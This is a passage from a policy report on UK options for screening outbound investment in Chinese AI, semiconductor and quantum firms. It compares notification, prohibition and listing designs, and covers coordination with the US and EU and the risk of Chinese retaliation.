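| Notification only | Government learns of the deal but cannot stop it | Exempt | Investors must research every target in the chosen fields and file a form |
| Narrow prohibition | Illegal if the chips pass a technical threshold | Exempt | Investors must research borderline targets, and officials must keep the thresholds up to date |
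| List of barred companies | Legal until ministers list the designer | Illegal once ministers list the supplier | Officials must investigate and justify each listing; investors only check names |

Notification is the only one of the three options that would give ministers the data they say they lack. It would probably make little work for officials. The US Treasury has received about five notifications a month, roughly the number that Britain's Investment Security Unit reviews every working day under the NSI Act. Kilcrease (2023), in testimony to a congressional commission, recommended a new Treasury office to coordinate outbound controls, but Britain could give the job to the existing unit. However, notification would not itself let officials block an investment. If they learned from a filing that a British fund was helping a company with no link to the UK build a targeting system for the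 Chinese army, they would have no power under the NSI Act to intervene.

A narrow prohibition, limited to military AI and the most advanced chips, would stop that deal. It would not affect most investors, though those considering deals close to the limits would still need lawyers. The government would learn very little from it, because investors do not report deals they abandon and would have no duty to report legal ones. Ministers would also have to decide what to prohibit before they had evidence of where the harmful deals were.

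A list would be the easiest design for investors to follow and would particularly help pension trustees. Torsten Bell, the pensions minister, confirmed in July 2025 that the Pensions Regulator had issued no specific guidance on holding Hong Kong-listed companies named in overseas sanctions orders, according to Parallel Parliament's *Pension Funds* (2025). A list is also the only design in the table that would cover shares traded in Hong Kong, where Goodman thinks most of the money goes. But it would work badly for start-ups. Officials would have to identify a young company as dangerous before a British investor found it, and its founders could move the work to a new company not on the list.

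Naming Chinese companies would also be hard to reconcile with how Britain now screens investment. McFadden told MPs in 2025 that the government was "actor agnostic", meaning it does not single out countries in advance. An American-style notification duty or prohibition would raise the same difficulty, because both require naming countries of concern.

Members of Congress have disagreed over similar choices. CNAS (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes one bill that relied on traditional sanctions tools and another that restricted investment by sector, while a House committee on China recommended combining the two. Britain could also combine designs, or introduce them in stages. It could first require notification of deals in the three fields, then add a prohibition if the filings revealed deals worth stopping. Starting with notification would burden investors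 least at first, but any harmful deal completed before the prohibition would stand unless Parliament also gave ministers power to unwind it.

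## Whether Britain should act together with its allies

Whichever of these designs Britain chose, a Chinese company that lost a British investor could look for one in another country. When investors from countries without restrictions replace barred ones, the country that barred its investors loses their profits and may change nothing in China. This replacement, known as backfilling, gives every government a reason to wait for the others to act first.

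The United States, which has the world's largest venture capital industry, already keeps its investors out of the most sensitive Chinese deals. A British ban would remove one of the remaining substitutes for American money, so it could achieve more now than it would have in 2023. But Britain also has a stronger incentive not to impose one, because British funds no longer compete with American ones for those deals.

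### Can other investors take their place?

Supporters of controls reply that specialist investors are harder to replace than money. Suppose a Beijing chip designer wants £20 million and Britain bars a London fund from providing it. A Chinese state-backed fund could supply the cash, but it would find it harder to supply a partner who has already built a chip company and knows the likely customers in Europe. The designer would lose only what the London fund offers over the next best investor. That would be almost no money, but it could be a lot of useful advice, provided the London fund knows something that investors in Paris or Singapore do not.

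If this is right, an agreement among the few countries with experienced technology investors would achieve most of what a worldwide one could.

There is little evidence on whether backfilling has happened since the American rules took effect in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that some US business groups worry that foreign firms will take any market share American companies lose in China, which is a concern about future sales as much as investment. Rhodium Group describes a similar worry inside the US Treasury, that American drug companies will lose access to Chinese innovation while European rivals keep it. Neither source counts deals in which a foreign investor replaced an American one.

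The current U.S. rules may also have left British funds few American investments to replace, because they allow many deals as long as the investor reports them. The U.S. Treasury has received roughly 100 notifications from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, so some American money is still going into less sensitive Chinese chip and AI companies. The October 2026 proposal would close the AI part of that market to Americans almost entirely. If British funds do replace American ones on any scale, they are more likely to do so after the final rule, which is due by March 2027.

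China's own controls may deter some investors from backing its AI companies. According to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026), China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Venture investors make most of their money when they sell their stakes. If the Chinese government can block sales to the richest buyers, a stake in a Chinese AI company is worth less to investors, including London funds, whatever British law allows.

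### What the G7 and the EU have done

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders, including Rishi Sunak, recognised that measures on outbound investment "could be important" alongside controls on exports and inbound investment. This wording let President Biden show that his allies accepted the idea, but it did not commit any of them to pass a law. The G7 does not appear to have agreed a shared rule since, and the United States is still the only member with an outbound investment programme.

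The European Commission has done more than Britain to gather evidence. It published a white paper on outbound investment in January 2024 and consulted the public on it. *EU Investment Screening* (Maiziere 2025), a briefing for the British technology trade body techUK, reports that the Commission and respondents agreed that the risks needed to be assessed. On 15 January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their investors' deals outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology.

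The recommendation set a common scope for member states' reviews, which were to cover current deals and past ones back to 1 January 2021. For chips, the scope runs from design software to the gases and wafers used in factories. For AI, it covers generative systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is also the main computing threshold for an American ban. It also covers generative systems trained largely on biological data, or designed for biotechnology, space or defence.

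Unlike the United States, the Commission named no country of concern. It advised member states not to exclude any destination from the review in advance, but to give priority to riskier ones and consider a country's past behaviour, including violations of the UN Charter. In principle, a German fund's stake in a quantum company in Oxford therefore falls within the review. This approach would suit British ministers, who already say they do not single out countries under the NSI Act.

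EU member states had to send the European Commission a progress report on their reviews of outbound investment by 15 July 2025 and a full report by 30 June 2026. They submitted the progress reports on time, according to the law firm Dechert's guide, *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The Commission planned to use the full reports to decide whether to act. Its *Commission calls on Member States to review outbound investments and assess risks* (2025) left open whether any further measures would be European, national or both.

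The Commission does not appear to have published the results or proposed a law in 2026. At the end of October, Rhodium Group still described European companies as unrestricted. Progress has been slow partly because investment policy belongs mainly to the member states, as Dechert notes. Commission recommendations are also not binding, and a government that cannot require its investors to provide information would face the same difficulty as Britain's.

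Even so, Britain could use the European exercise as a model for its own review, for which the Department for Business and Trade published no list of technologies or period to be covered. If Britain asked investors about the same technologies and years as the European exercise, it could compare its figures with its neighbours'. It could also find out whether investors from one country had taken deals that investors from another had turned down.

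### What Washington offers, and what it may ask for

The United States can give allies a reason to adopt their own controls, because its current rules let the Treasury Secretary exempt certain deals involving people or companies from a designated country. Under the regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Excepted transaction*, the Secretary must first consider whether the country is addressing "substantially similar" national security risks from outbound investment. The Secretary must also determine that measures the country's government has taken or may take are likely to deal adequately with the American concern about that type of deal.

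The main benefit for Britain would be less duplication. The British subsidiary of an American bank might be able to follow only British rules on a deal, instead of both British and American ones. The US Treasury would grant this exemption only if British controls did much the same job, so the subsidiary would still face similar limits on its investments.

Britain would struggle to qualify for an exemption from the US rules today, because ministers can block a joint venture that takes British intellectual property to China but not a London fund's investment in a Beijing chip designer. There is no public sign that Britain has asked for an exemption, or that the US Treasury has designated any country for one.

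The exemption could also be dropped from Part 851, the new set of rules. This is unlikely, because *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, January 2026) reports that the COINS Act "largely retains" the existing exceptions. Still, a British government that wanted to rely on the exemption would be wise to wait for the final rule.

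The COINS Act, in a section reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Multilateral Engagement and Coordination*, also calls for a US Treasury strategy to encourage and help allied governments to develop "comparable" prohibitions and notification rules. The Treasury should produce the strategy within 180 days of the new regulations and consider offering technical help. Within a year of the regulations, it must also send Congress a report, followed by another every year for four years. Each report must list the countries the United States will target for cooperation and describe the obstacles they face. If the final rule comes out on the last permitted day, the first report will be due in March 2028. Britain would be an obvious country to list because it has a large financial sector and no outbound regime.

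The US Treasury may have few staff for this work. Egan and colleagues report that Congress authorised up to $150 million for the whole programme, but Treasury requested only seven new staff and less than $10 million. Pressure on allies is more likely to come through trade negotiations, where the US has separate staff and can offer larger rewards.

Rhodium Group forecasts in an October 2026 note that the United States will press trading partners to harmonise their investment screening and export controls, using the economic security clauses in its recent trade deals. It expects American companies to complain about foreign rivals that face no restrictions, and about foreign firms that come to see American executives as a liability. The note does not mention Britain, and the United States has not yet publicly made such a demand of Britain.

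In the general terms of the Economic Prosperity Deal, announced in May 2025, Britain and the United States undertook to cooperate on investment security measures and export controls. The terms are not legally binding and do not mention outbound investment. "Investment security" is broad enough to include outbound screening, but it also describes the inbound screening that both countries already carry out. By contrast, the joint statement that the United States and the EU issued that August refers to both inbound and outbound investment. American negotiators could therefore raise outbound screening with Britain under the deal, but they could not fairly say that Britain had already agreed to introduce it.

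### Washington, Europe or a separate policy

Britain could align its rules closely with the American ones. Congress has given this idea the clearest support, through the COINS Act. The British government came closest to it in June 2023, when Sunak and Biden issued the Atlantic Declaration, but ministers have never proposed copying the American rules. Alignment would do most to prevent backfilling, since British and American investors would have to turn down the same deals. It would also be simplest for London firms with American parents, which already follow the American rules.

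The second option is to act with the EU and the rest of the G7. Oliver Dowden leaned towards this in 2024, when he promised to consult allies before deciding whether to go further, and the European Commission has taken the same cautious approach with its member states. A broad group would leave Chinese companies fewer alternatives and make each member less exposed. But waiting until every member is ready could take years, and Britain has no vote on EU decisions.

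Others want Britain to set its own policy and keep trading with China where the risk is low. The most prominent is the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which supports this approach to China in general but has not applied it to outbound investment. Alongside its "red zone", the committee wants the government to negotiate better access to the Chinese market and increase export finance in selected sectors. Anas Sarwar, the trade minister, has also spoken to CNA about balancing relations with the United States and China. RUSI observes that political concern about dependence on American technology has grown since President Trump's re-election, and that the Treasury and other economic departments have tried to attract Chinese investment. Both make it harder to win domestic support for close alignment with Washington.

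Britain could combine these courses by using different ones for different tasks. It could follow the European model and gather evidence now, since that requires neither an agreement with other countries nor a list of hostile ones. If it later banned some deals, the case for coordinating with Washington would be stronger, because British funds could replace American investors more easily than they could replace investors from elsewhere.

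### The price of alignment

China could retaliate against any country that restricts investment in its technology companies, and it has been building the legal means to do so. China Money Network reports that rules in force since June 2026 let Chinese authorities review overseas investments and transfers that may affect national interests. The rules cover sending technical experts abroad, running training programmes there, and moving goods and data. Joint ventures, technology licences and shared research projects could need more approvals.

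The rules are part of a wider Chinese strategy to shield domestic industries from Western sanctions, tariffs and technology controls, including the American limits on outbound investment. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics says the rules mainly target Chinese companies and investors that might take sensitive technology beyond Beijing's control. But officials can also delay a British company's joint research project by withholding approval. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks the restrictions could limit Europe's access to Chinese AI expertise even without a dispute.

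Britain has a lot to lose if China retaliates. Its trade with China is worth £140 billion a year, about 7% of its total trade, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. A narrow law on AI, chips and quantum technology would leave nearly all of that trade alone, but Beijing could retaliate in another industry. Acting in a large group would help, because China would have to punish several important customers at once. Acting only with the United States would give less protection and might draw Britain into quarrels between Washington and Beijing, whose truce Rhodium Group calls "already shaky".

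The other drawback is that the United States can change its rules without consulting Britain. In January 2026 Egan and colleagues, specialists in this area of law, expected the COINS Act largely to codify existing rules, without expanding them dramatically. Nine months later the US Treasury proposed to ban investment in every covered Chinese AI developer and to extend the rules to biotechnology. If Britain had copied the American AI thresholds in early 2025, Parliament would now have to decide whether to abandon them too. The COINS Act also lasts only seven years, so Britain could end up enforcing rules that the United States had let lapse.

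Some of the American rules depend on lists that other officials keep. WilmerHale explains that under the October proposal, a deal that would otherwise need only a notification becomes illegal if the target is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list). A British law that referred to the list would give the Pentagon some control over what London funds may buy.

Britain could avoid that by writing its own list of technologies, starting with those that both the Americans and the Europeans consider sensitive, and letting ministers amend it by regulation. But the US Treasury can withdraw the exemption by public notice if it considers this appropriate, and it might do so if British rules stayed narrow while American ones expanded. British firms that had come to rely on the exemption would then press ministers to follow each American change.
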